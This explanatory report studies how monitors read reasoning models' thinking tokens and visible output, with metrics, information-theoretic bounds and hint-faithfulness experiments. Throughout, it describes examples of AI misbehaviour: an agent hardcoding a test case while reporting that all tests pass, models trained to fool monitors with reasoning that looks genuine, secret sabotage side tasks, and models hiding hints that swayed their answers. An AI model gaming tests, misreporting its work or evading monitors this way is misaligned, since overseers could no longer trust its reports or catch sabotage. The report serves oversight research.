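# Monitoring reasoning models by reading both their thinking tokens and their visible output

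## What a reasoning model writes and what a monitor can read

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers a question or takes an action. It writes this reasoning in a separate channel, and the text there is called its thinking tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Everything else the model produces is visible output, including its answer, the commands it runs as an agent and the files it edits. A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a transcript and scores how suspicious it is. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already run monitors. A monitor can read the output, the thinking tokens or both, and the choice affects what it catches, how much it costs to run and whether an outsider can run it.

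People were asking ordinary language models to "think step by step" before reasoning models existed. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), this prompted reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Reasoning models learn to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards the final answer and rewards the thinking only for leading to it. Their thinking tokens may therefore contain things that training penalises in an answer, such as a plan to cheat.

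How much of a model's thinking an outsider can read depends on the provider. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and did not show users its raw thinking tokens. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring as the reasons. The company argued that if the hidden text was faithful and legible, OpenAI could "read the mind" of the model and might one day check the text for signs of manipulating the user. For that to work, OpenAI could not train the thinking tokens to comply with its policies. It did not want to show users the untrained text, so it gave them a model-written summary. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese developer, instead released its R1 model openly under the MIT licence on 20 January 2025. The press release, which Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*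 reproduces in English, adds that customers of the paid interface could also get the chain of thought.

### The parts of a response

In an invented example, a shop's software has a function, `round_price`, that should round an amount to two decimal places. One test fails because the function returns 2.67 for 2.675, and the test expects 2.68. The computer stores 2.675 as a binary fraction slightly below the true value, so ordinary rounding goes down. The proper fix is to use decimal arithmetic. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the function, and the agent adds a line that returns 2.68 whenever the input is exactly 2.675. The test now passes, but the function still rounds 1.005 incorrectly.

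| Part | What it holds in the example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The request, the source file and the failing test |
| Thinking tokens | "Decimal would fix this properly but changes the return type. The tests only check 2.675. Return 2.68 for that input and the suite goes green." |
| Reasoning summary | "Traced the failure to floating-point storage and chose a small fix." |
| Visible reasoning | "Binary floats hold 2.675 slightly low, so it rounds down. I added handling for this." |
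| Final answer | "All tests now pass." |
| Tool calls | An edit that inserts `if amount == 2.675: return 2.68`, then a command that runs the tests |

Anyone who reads the edit in the tool call closely can see the trick, and the thinking tokens contain the plan behind it. The summary, the visible reasoning and the final answer contain no false statements, but they don't help a monitor.

Software can split a response like this because developers train models to mark the boundary. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a template with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer, and a reward for following the format. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the response further. The thinking section contains the reasoning steps and a preliminary conclusion, and the text after the closing tag contains a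 tidier step-by-step solution followed by the final answer. The model therefore often writes out its work on a problem twice, the second time for the reader.

For this reason, the phrase "chain-of-thought analysis" is ambiguous. It may mean reading the reasoning in the visible answer or reading the thinking tokens, and a result about one may not hold for the other. This report uses "thinking tokens" for the text in the separate channel, whatever a given author calls it, and "elicited reasoning" for steps that someone asks a model to write in its visible answer. An explanation that the model volunteers in its answer, as in the table, is visible output like the rest of the answer.

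### How a monitor reaches a verdict

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a prototype test. Agents received an ordinary software task and a secret side task, such as installing a package with a severe security hole. The monitor received the main task and the transcript, but not the secret request. It was told to judge whether the agent was pursuing anything other than its assignment. The instructions gave examples, such as writing backdoors or presenting unrelated actions as progress on the task, and excluded refusals and any hacking that the main task itself called for. The monitor had to finish with a number between 0 and 1.

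That number is the suspicion score. The prompt asks for a probability, but a score of 0.12 may not mean a 12% chance, so the evaluator has to work out which scores count as high. METR ran the agents on main tasks alone and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of these runs. The threshold can be surprisingly low. In one run, the side task was to copy a particular phrase into a notes file. The agent slipped the phrase in, searched the file to confirm it was there, and then wrote it again. A GPT-5 monitor that could not read the agent's reasoning scored the run at 0.03, below the threshold of 0.12 for that monitor and agent, and so did not flag it.

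With 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate falls. When METR accounted for the resulting uncertainty, some confidence intervals widened to roughly 50 percentage points. A gap of a few points between two monitors at this false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the innocent sample is large.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a monitor can go wrong, the information gap and elicitation error. There is an information gap when the monitor cannot tell from the reasoning what the model will do, for example because the reasoning is in code. Elicitation error means that the monitor misjudges behaviour it is able to identify. In a clear case of misjudgement from METR's transcripts, GPT-4o, acting as monitor, noted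 that an agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding weaknesses in Linux systems, but explained this away as a possible route to the main goal. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the bigger problem with current models, which have little capacity for hidden codes. If so, a stronger monitor or a better prompt should help more than a tool for decoding the reasoning.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate, precision and AUC

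Suppose an evaluator has 20 bad transcripts and 100 innocent ones, and a monitor flags 16 of the bad and 5 of the innocent. Its catch rate (also called true positive rate, or recall) is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its false-alarm rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, here 16 out of 21, or 76%. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise the catch rate and the false-alarm rate but cannot lower either.

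Precision depends heavily on how common bad transcripts are. If the same monitor reads 100,000 transcripts of which 100 are bad, it catches 80 and raises 4,995 false alarms, so its precision falls below 2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where responding to a flag takes little effort, such as having the model generate its action again. If a human has to review every flag, precision this low is probably unworkable.

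AUC, the area under the curve, measures a monitor's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots catch rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Two monitors can have the same AUC and still perform very differently in use. AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one bad and one innocent transcript, in which the monitor scores the bad one higher. Four bad and four innocent transcripts make 16 such pairs. Monitor A scores three of the bad transcripts above every innocent one and the fourth below them all, so it ranks 12 pairs correctly and has an AUC of 0.75. Monitor B scores all four bad transcripts above three of the innocent ones but gives the remaining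 innocent one its highest score, which also yields 12 correct pairs and an AUC of 0.75. If an operator can tolerate no false alarms, A catches three of the four bad transcripts and B catches none. The catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate is therefore more useful to an operator than AUC.

Some published measures resemble these rates without matching them. Yang and colleagues planted misleading hints in exam questions and report an "over-sensitivity" of 54.7% for their monitor on the model Qwen3-14B. They multiply the share of responses that the monitor flags by the share in which the model keeps its original answer despite the hint. The product equals the share of wrongly flagged responses only if the two events are independent. Even then, it is a share of all responses, whereas a false-alarm rate is a share of innocent responses only. They attribute the false alarms to the monitor reacting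 to local wording and missing what the model did overall, which is still plausible.

### Three reading scopes

An output-only monitor reads the visible output, a reasoning-only monitor reads the thinking tokens, and a hybrid monitor reads both. In the rounding example, the output-only monitor gets the odd line of code without the model's reason for writing it. The reasoning-only monitor gets the plan but can't confirm whether the model carried it out. The hybrid monitor can check the plan against the edit.

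In Anwar and colleagues' formal definitions of the single-text monitors, an output monitor estimates a property of interest, such as whether the code special-cases a test, from the prompt and the output. A reasoning monitor estimates the same property from the prompt and the thinking tokens. Anwar and colleagues assume that the property depends on the output and perhaps the prompt, so a reasoning monitor in effect predicts the output from the reasoning and then judges the prediction. Their baseline is a monitor that gets only the prompt. If the best possible prompt-only monitor is right 70% of the time and the best possible reasoning monitor 90%, the thinking tokens add 20 percentage points of accuracy.

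Papers use different names for these scopes, which matters when comparing their figures. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) call them CoT-only, action-only and all-messages, though they once describe the action-only monitor as reading both texts, apparently by mistake. The "CoT monitor" of Anwar and colleagues never reads the output. Korbak and colleagues use the same term for a system that reads the chain of thought "and other relevant information", which may well include the output, and Yang and colleagues by default pool the flags from the reasoning and the response. METR labels its runs "hidden reasoning" or "visible reasoning" according to whether the monitor received the agent's reasoning trace, raw or summarised. The monitor had the output in both cases, so METR is comparing output-only with hybrid monitoring.

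### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade it from 0 to 4. Gibberish, or reasoning in a different language from the prompt, gets a 0. Text that is easy to follow throughout gets a 4, even if the reasoning is confused or uninformative. Five models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged between 97% and just under 100% of the maximum score on hard problems they had solved. The tests gave the models no reason to hide anything.

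Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce legible reasoning. DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For R1, the company added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, which *DeepSeek-R1* reports slightly reduced performance. Both this reward and the safety reward, which scored the whole response including the reasoning, acted directly on the thinking tokens, so R1 is an imperfect example of a model trained without direct rewards on its thinking.

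Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a chain of reasoning. Researchers instead plant a hint in the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and look for any mention of it in the reasoning. If the hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, that is evidence of unfaithfulness. Mentioning the hint does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. Faithfulness also differs from agreement between the thinking tokens and the answer, since both can contain the same false account.

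Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of the model's behaviour from the text it reads. Wang and colleagues measure it with planted hints that contain the right answer. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, the hint accounts for at least half of the correct answers in the hinted runs, so a monitor should attribute at least half of those answers to the hint. A monitor that attributes only 30% of them to the hint scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The score is capped at 1, which makes the test lenient because a monitor that credits the hint every time also gets full marks.

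Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. Suppose the thinking tokens in the rounding example had read, "The developer only cares about 2.675, so a constant is what they want," but the model actually special-cases tests because doing so earned reward in training, whatever developers want. The explanation is false, but it includes the constant, so a monitor that reads it can flag the response. This is consistent with the mathematics of Anwar and colleagues, in which an after-the-fact explanation, or even an excerpt of the output, can carry information about what the model produces. Thinking tokens must carry such information to help a monitor, but that alone is not sufficient. Thinking tokens that named only the file and the function would help predict the output but wouldn't reveal the special case.

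The reverse also happens. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model acknowledged that it had relied on a misleading hint in the question's metadata. The monitor read this admission but did not flag the response, because it judged that the model had made reasonable use of the information provided.

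## When reasoning tells a monitor more than the output does

Whether the thinking tokens tell a monitor anything beyond the output depends on what it is looking for. A monitor that read code perfectly could tell from the code alone whether it special-cases a test, but the reasoning may be the only evidence of why a model gave an answer. Real monitors read imperfectly, so the reasoning can help in either case, provided the model writes down something relevant.

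### The prompt, the reasoning, the output and the property

Anwar and colleagues describe a response with four variables: the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O and the property Y that the monitor is looking for. Arrows show which variables directly influence which others:

X → Z,  (X, Z) → O,  (X, O) → Y

The model reads the prompt, writes its reasoning (Z) and then produces the output from both. The property (Y) depends on the output and possibly the prompt. In the rounding example, Y is "yes" if the edit special-cases 2.675. No arrow runs from Z to Y, because the reasoning doesn't change what the edit does.

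In this notation, the output monitor reads X and O, the reasoning monitor reads X and Z, and the prompt-only monitor reads only X. Each monitor assigns a probability to each value of Y and predicts the most probable one. Its accuracy is the chance that this prediction is right.

The best possible reasoning monitor has the exact probability of each output the model could produce after a given stretch of reasoning. It scores each output as a perfect output monitor would, then averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities. If the reasoning leaves a 90% chance of an edit with the special case, this monitor gives the property a probability of 90%. It can't do better because it doesn't have access to the edit the model made.

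### How much the reasoning can add to the prompt

Write δ for the accuracy of the best reasoning monitor minus the accuracy of the best prompt-only monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

The term I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning, given the prompt. It measures how much, on average, reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. It is zero if the reasoning adds no information about the property. For a yes-or-no property that is equally likely either way, it is at most one bit, or about 0.69 nats, the unit the bound uses. The gain δ can't be negative because the best monitor could always ignore the reasoning.

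Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt special-case a test, and the thinking tokens mention the plan in 80% of those responses and never in the others. The best prompt-only monitor is right half the time and the best reasoning monitor is right 90% of the time, a gain of 40 percentage points. The mutual information is about 0.42 nats, which limits the gain to at most 92 points. This bound is loose partly because the proof uses the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities, when the gap between their highest values can never exceed half that sum. Using half the sum lowers the limit to 46 points.

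The bound is therefore better at showing when a gain is impossible than at predicting its size. Anwar and colleagues also calculate the minimum information needed to reach a given accuracy. For an evenly balanced yes-or-no property, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits, 90% requires 0.53 and 99% requires 0.92. A reasoning monitor can be highly reliable only if the thinking tokens nearly always reveal the property.

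Anwar and colleagues split the information that the reasoning carries about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information that the reasoning gives about the output is the sum of what it gives about the property being monitored and what it gives about the rest of the output. If the total is zero, the reasoning gives no information about the property, and the monitor gains nothing by reading it. Shared information between the reasoning and the output is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because all of it may concern the rest of the output. This happens, for example, when the thinking tokens name only the file and the function to edit.

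*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites an experimental result that models have more trouble evading a monitor when the task requires them to compute in writing. But although reasoning that a model needs to solve the task must carry information about the output, it may not carry information about the property the monitor is meant to detect.

### When the output settles the property

In the graph, only X and O have arrows into Y. Someone who knows the prompt and the output therefore learns nothing more about the property from the reasoning, or in symbols I(Y; Z | X, O) = 0. Anwar and colleagues use this identity inside a proof. What it implies for a hybrid monitor is a derivation from their graph and not a result they state. Since

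P(Y | X, O, Z) = P(Y | X, O),

the best hybrid monitor assigns every transcript the same probabilities as the best output-only monitor. It makes the same guesses, and at any threshold it has the same catch rate and the same false-alarm rate.

This holds even if the output leaves some doubt, for instance because reviewers disagree about what counts as special-casing. It stops holding if the reviewers read the thinking tokens before they label the code, because the reasoning then directly influences their labels. An evaluator who wants to know how much the reasoning helps detect bad code should not show it to the reviewers who label the code.

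One of Anwar and colleagues' coding transcripts fits the graph well. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to write a function that removes any nested tuple from a tuple (a fixed list of values in Python). The prompt contained two tests, and the researchers held back a third. In its reasoning, the model described going through the elements and skipping any that were tuples, which is the correct general method. But its code returned the expected results for the two test inputs and an empty tuple for everything else. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning found a general solution and passed it. Anyone who read the code would have seen the two test inputs typed into it. Training had rewarded the model for getting past the monitor, so the transcript shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

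In a transcript from a run without that reward, the model wrote "so we can hardcode the results" and then hardcoded them. The reasoning is accurate, but a careful reader could see the hardcoding from the code alone.

### When the property is the cause of the output

Suppose an exam prompt contains the answer key by mistake, and the model answers C, which is correct. A monitor has to decide whether the model copied the answer, but the output is the same whether the model copied it or worked it out. The difference lies in what happened inside the model between the prompt and the answer, which may also have influenced the thinking tokens. The reasoning can therefore carry information that the output lacks.

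Suppose the model answers C in 100 runs, copying from the key in 60 of them and solving the problem in the other 40. An output-only monitor does best by calling every run copied, and it is right 60% of the time. If the model mentions using the key in its thinking tokens in 45 of the copied runs and in none of the others, a monitor that reads those tokens can flag those 45 runs and pass the remaining 55, which makes it right 85% of the time.

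The output alone sometimes indicates how a model reached its answer. If a model almost never chooses D on an easy question, but does so when given an answer key that wrongly lists D, that is strong evidence of copying. The thinking tokens are most useful when copying and honest work would produce the same output.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as copying. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses a counterfactual definition, under which a hint motivated the answer if the model would probably have chosen a different one without it. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, read the prompt with the hint, the reasoning and the final answer, then gave a verdict and a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the hint is an answer key, and the model copies C from it but would have worked out C anyway. By this definition the key didn't motivate the answer, even if the thinking tokens openly describe the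 copying. An exam board would probably still call that cheating. A monitor can therefore score badly on such a test because it judges whether the model copied, not whether the hint changed the answer.

Published evaluations mix properties of the output with properties of its cause. *Learning to Be Monitored* describes a taxonomy by Guan and colleagues that helps separate them. Outcome-property evaluations cover properties an evaluator can label from the actions or outputs, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution. Intervention evaluations test whether a change to the prompt influenced the behaviour, as in the leaked-key case. Process evaluations test whether a monitor can find evidence of a valid route to a correct answer.

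In a process evaluation, the property being monitored may belong to the reasoning itself. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests monitors on difficult physics problems where the written argument can fail even though the conclusion looks acceptable. A monitor that checks only conclusions misses these failures. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not cover properties of the process or of the model, such as whether the model is aware of its situation, so their theorems don't count against reading the thinking tokens for motives.

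### Why real monitors gain even when the output settles the property

In practice, no output monitor is perfect. Anwar and colleagues show that a real reasoning monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best possible. Here ε is at most the sum of the information gap, which arises when the monitor mispredicts the output, and the elicitation error, which arises when it misjudges the output. Both are averages of a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

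An output-only monitor doesn't have to predict the output, so it has no information gap, but it can still misjudge what it reads. In a change of 2,000 lines, a single odd constant is easy to miss or to mistake for a legitimate exception. A monitor that reads only the reasoning has to predict the code, but a sentence such as "The tests only check 2.675" makes the judgement much easier. If that reduces error by more than the prediction adds, the reasoning monitor is more accurate despite having less information.

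Anwar and colleagues explain this with usable information, the information that a reader of limited ability can extract. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so a note listing them adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it helps anyone without the time to work them out. Similarly, thinking tokens can contain a plain statement of what a weak monitor would struggle to infer from the code. Of two monitors with the same kind of limits, the reasoning monitor has the lower expected error (measured by a standard penalty for misplaced confidence) if its advantage in usable information exceeds any extra error it makes in using that information.

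A hybrid monitor can therefore do better in the hard-coding case too, because the plan in the thinking tokens can point it to the suspicious line. But an imperfect reader can also do worse by reading more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that rationalisation or biased reasoning in the thinking tokens may mislead a monitor even when the model made no deliberate attempt to do so. If a model writes that the developer only cares about 2.675, a real monitor might accept an excuse that a perfect reader would discount. The theory can't determine which effect is larger for a given monitor, so this has to be tested experimentally.

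A copy of the monitored model may sometimes be a better monitor than a stronger general-purpose model. If a model reasons in a private code, most of the monitor's error may come from the information gap. Anwar and colleagues point out that a copy of the model closes this gap because it predicts its own outputs correctly. The copy may still misjudge the behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also makes freedom from collusion a condition of good monitoring, which is harder to establish when a model monitors a copy of itself.

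### Judging the reasoning before the action

Because the thinking tokens come before the action, a monitor can sometimes respond before any harm occurs. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking a flagged response, replacing it with a safer action or reviewing it more closely. For a single command, the advantage over an output-only monitor may be small, since software can hold the command until the monitor has read it. The advantage is larger when harm builds up over many ordinary-looking commands. An agent that intends to steal a database may begin by creating a folder and compressing some files. Its thinking tokens could reveal this purpose at the first command, but the commands may not reveal it until the agent connects to an outside server.

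A monitor that judges early cannot use the output. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best output monitor is at least as accurate as the best reasoning monitor, and that the difference is at most √(2 · I(Y; O | X, Z)). Here I(Y; O | X, Z) is the information the output adds about the property, beyond what the prompt and the reasoning provide. It is large only if several outputs could follow from the reasoning and the property depends on which one the model produces.

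The reasoning usually makes clear whether a response will contain any code. It may also show finer details, such as whether the code will use a particular external library, if the model names the library while planning. Anwar and colleagues give a difficult case, in which code crashes because it runs out of stack memory. The thinking tokens may describe a correct recursive algorithm, and the crash may depend on a later choice to pass a large matrix by value, which copies it at every call. Early monitoring therefore works better for plans than for flaws like this one.

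An agent may also write down a harmful plan and then abandon it. If the monitor is meant to detect harmful actions, an early flag on that transcript is a false alarm. An operator may still want to know about the plan, and Korbak and colleagues argue that reasoning can reveal a model's goals early, even when the model takes no misaligned action.

### Must a model write its reasoning down?

All of these gains depend on the model writing something useful in its thinking tokens. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. On some hard tasks, models need to reason in writing, and on other tasks they tend to do it anyway. The argument from necessity runs roughly as follows:

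1. The most severe harms require long planning and reasoning.
2. Current models can't reason at length without writing down intermediate results.
3. People can understand what they write.
4. A monitor that reads the thinking tokens can therefore detect the most severe misbehaviour.

Korbak and colleagues think a model would probably need long reasoning to commit sabotage or secretly copy itself to another computer, since both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. Whether severe harms in general need long reasoning is, they say, an open question. If a company lets a model approve payments or change medical records, one short action may do serious damage.

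The claim that models need written reasoning comes from the design of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. Information in a Transformer passes through a fixed series of layers in order. The model can send a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token and reading it in again, so the written reasoning serves as working memory.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out between one readable piece of text and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add both pairs and one to add their sums. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text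 length, the depth is at most 4,490 in the version with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 in the version with 27 billion, so the limit on silent reasoning is only about 2.6 times higher in a model 27 times larger.

Other architectures could remove the limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text in a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next. The depth can be greater still in models that feed unreadable hidden states back in place of written tokens, and it has no bound in models with a persistent memory that nobody can read. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that depth has risen slowly across openly released models and expect that to continue if developers only scale up standard Transformers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist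 as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A change of design seems to be a more immediate threat to this premise than a gradual increase in size.

Model size does matter on easier tasks, where a larger model may not need to show its work even if a smaller one does. Anwar and colleagues trained two models to solve simple equations while leading a monitor to expect a wrong answer. The model with 3 billion parameters learned to leave steps out of its reasoning, and its share of correct answers fell from nearly 100% to almost 60%. The model with 7 billion parameters fooled the monitor almost completely and still earned a high reward for the task.

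Korbak and colleagues attribute the text's readability to pretraining, in which models learn to imitate human writing and so pick up the usual meanings of words. Later training can weaken this effect. If developers greatly scale up reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results, nothing in that reward keeps the reasoning legible. A low figure on Sheffield and colleagues' depth measure wouldn't reveal this problem, because the measure counts tokens as readable based on the model's architecture and origins, even if later training has made the reasoning illegible.

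These premises also don't fully support the conclusion. They guarantee that some of the reasoning for a hard task appears in the text, which makes a long plan hard to hide, but the incriminating part may be short enough for the model to handle without writing it down. For example, a model could work through a long programming problem in its thinking tokens and never mention its decision to add a backdoor.

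The argument from propensity covers cases in which the model could have left its intentions out of its reasoning. Models that cheat or sabotage have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning, and one that fell for a planted instruction wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from this habit. For the leaked key, it must be almost entirely habit, because copying a letter takes so little computation that the model doesn't need to mention it. Thinking tokens can add the most to a perfect reading of the output when a monitor is looking for such a leak, but necessity gives the least reason to expect the model to mention it.

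Models don't always reveal in their reasoning what influenced them. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares explicit instructions with details in the context that shift a model's behaviour without telling it what to do. Explicit instructions tend to appear in the reasoning, even when the prompt also pressures the model to conceal them. When the same influence was implicit, the monitor's detection rate fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of four settings and by 11 points in a third. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models did not acknowledge the hint in either their thinking tokens or their answers in 11.8% of the cases where it had influenced them.

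Training can also make models less likely to reveal cheating in their reasoning, even when the reasoning isn't penalised. In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a model solved maths problems for a checker that wrongly accepted any negative number, a flaw the instructions hinted at. The model was rewarded only for passing the checker. By the end of training, it exploited the flaw in 99% of its responses, often after reasoning that looked genuine and included correct steps. A monitor that read only the prompt and the reasoning was right 32% of the time. In the coding task, the same kind of training produced nearly as much cheating, but the monitor was right 92% of the time because the models kept writing that they would hard-code the answers.

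Korbak and colleagues expect that a model might also drop the habit if it learned that its reasoning was being monitored, or if training penalised long reasoning. They conclude that where a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't provide strong evidence of safety. In the leaked-key example, the model copied in 15 of the 55 runs that never mention using the key, so the lack of a mention lowers the chance of copying from 60% to 27%. If the model mentioned the key in only 15 of the 60 runs where it copied, the lack of a mention would lower the chance only to 53%.

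## When thinking tokens and the answer disagree

When a hint in the prompt sways a model's answer, the model may mention the hint in its thinking tokens, in its answer, in both or in neither. How often each happens determines how much a monitor misses if it can read only one of the two texts. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a study by Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, counts all four outcomes.

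### What each text reveals about a hint

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model saw each question with six different hints, one at a time, all pointing to the same wrong option. The analysis covers only the 10,506 of 35,856 hinted runs in which the model chose that option.

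A program then searched the thinking tokens and the answer separately for keywords. For a hint that cited a professor, the keywords were "professor", "expert" and "authority". One match anywhere in a text counted as a mention.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking tokens mention the hint** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| **Thinking tokens do not** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

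Young calls the 5,820 cases in the top right "thinking-answer divergence". A monitor that searched only the answer for the same keywords would find the hint in 3,450 cases (32.8%). Searching only the thinking tokens would find it in 9,222 (87.8%), and searching both would find it in 9,270 (88.2%), so including the answer adds less than half a percentage point.

In the remaining 11.8% of cases, the model mentions the hint in neither its thinking tokens nor its answer. The hint may have had no effect in some of these cases, since a guessing model can pick the hinted option by chance. In the others, a monitor would need evidence beyond the text, such as the model's internal activations, to detect the hint's influence.

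The half-point gain leaves out part of the answer's value, because it counts only the extra mentions of the hint that the answer contains. Young had already used the answers to select cases in which the model chose the hinted option. A monitor in use doesn't start out knowing which option the model chose. Thinking tokens that discuss the professor's opinion at length may end with the model accepting or rejecting it, and the letter in the answer shows which.

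Young emphasises that the mismatch is one-sided, with 121 thinking-only cases for every answer-only case. Much of this imbalance arises because hints appear far more often in thinking tokens than in answers. If mentions in the two texts were statistically independent, the same totals would give a ratio of about 15 to 1 and 6,194 thinking-only cases, more than the 5,820 he found. Mentions in the two are related, however, since the hint appears in 37% of answers when it also appears in the thinking tokens and in 4% when it doesn't.

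### Differences between models and hints

The share of cases in which a model mentions the hint in its thinking tokens but not in its answer ranges from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and exceeds 80% for five of the 12 models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its thinking traces and in none of its 819 answers.

A low thinking-only share can mean that a model mentions hints in both texts or that it rarely mentions them at all. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, gives the rate for each text. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in 99.3% of its thinking traces and 79.9% of its answers. Seed-1.6-Flash, whose thinking-only share is also fairly low at 32.6%, mentioned it in 59.5% and 29.8%. Combining the two papers' figures, about 38% of Seed-1.6-Flash's cases mention the hint in neither text, compared with under 1% for Qwen3.5-27B. Seed-1.6-Flash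 also accounts for about 18 of the 48 cases in which only the answer mentions the hint. Reading the answer as well therefore helps slightly more when a model mentions hints less often in its thinking tokens, but for Seed-1.6-Flash it still adds only about 3 percentage points.

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Cases | Mentioned only in thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 652 | 72.2% |
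| Unethical information | An answer obtained by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Grader | The answer that an automated grading system expects | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | A data tag containing an answer key | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| Visual pattern | No added text, but the wrong option moved to position A | 186 | 40.9% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

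Models seem most open about the professor hint, which they mention in both their thinking tokens and their visible output in 58.8% of cases and in neither in only 2.4%. The hint they most often mention only in their thinking tokens is their own earlier answer. There is nothing disreputable about that hint, so models don't seem to be simply admitting to respectable influences and hiding disreputable ones.

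The low overall figure for this hint also partly reflects which models followed it. DeepSeek-R1, one of the more open models, followed the professor on 328 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale followed the professor on only 82, and in 80 of those it mentioned the hint only in its thinking tokens. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Step-3.5-Flash also left the professor out of their answers more than 90% of the time.

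### What keyword matching counts

Some keywords are ordinary words in exam reasoning. "Consistent" counts as a mention of the earlier answer, "source" as a mention of the metadata, and "evaluation" as a mention of the grader. "Sequence" counts as a mention of the visual-pattern hint, so a biology question about a DNA sequence could trigger a match even if the model never noticed the reordering. The thinking traces typically exceed 4,000 tokens and many answers are a single letter, so accidental matches will fall mostly in the thinking tokens and inflate the thinking-only share.

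Keyword matching also misses real admissions. Young quotes an answer in which Qwen3.5-27B chooses D "to satisfy the automated grading system described in the prompt". The quoted passage gives the model's reason but contains none of the three grader keywords, "grader", "scoring" and "evaluation". Unless one appears elsewhere in the answer, the program recorded this as an omission.

Applying the keyword list to the experiment's 5,976 runs with no hint would show how often the words appear by accident. Young checked a different detector this way, a list of 38 longer phrases such as "answer key database". In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) reports that those phrases appear in 74.4% of 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The looser keywords match in 87.8% of nearly the same cases. Accidental matches may account for part of the difference, but the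 longer phrases also miss some real mentions.

Even a real mention of the hint doesn't show that the model relied on it. In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. A phrase detector counts this as an acknowledgement. Young's stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, looked for evidence that the reasoning depended on the hint and counted the example as a failure to acknowledge it. The judge found such dependence in 69.7% of cases overall but only 53.9% of those with the professor hint, although nearly all the thinking traces in the latter contain a keyword.

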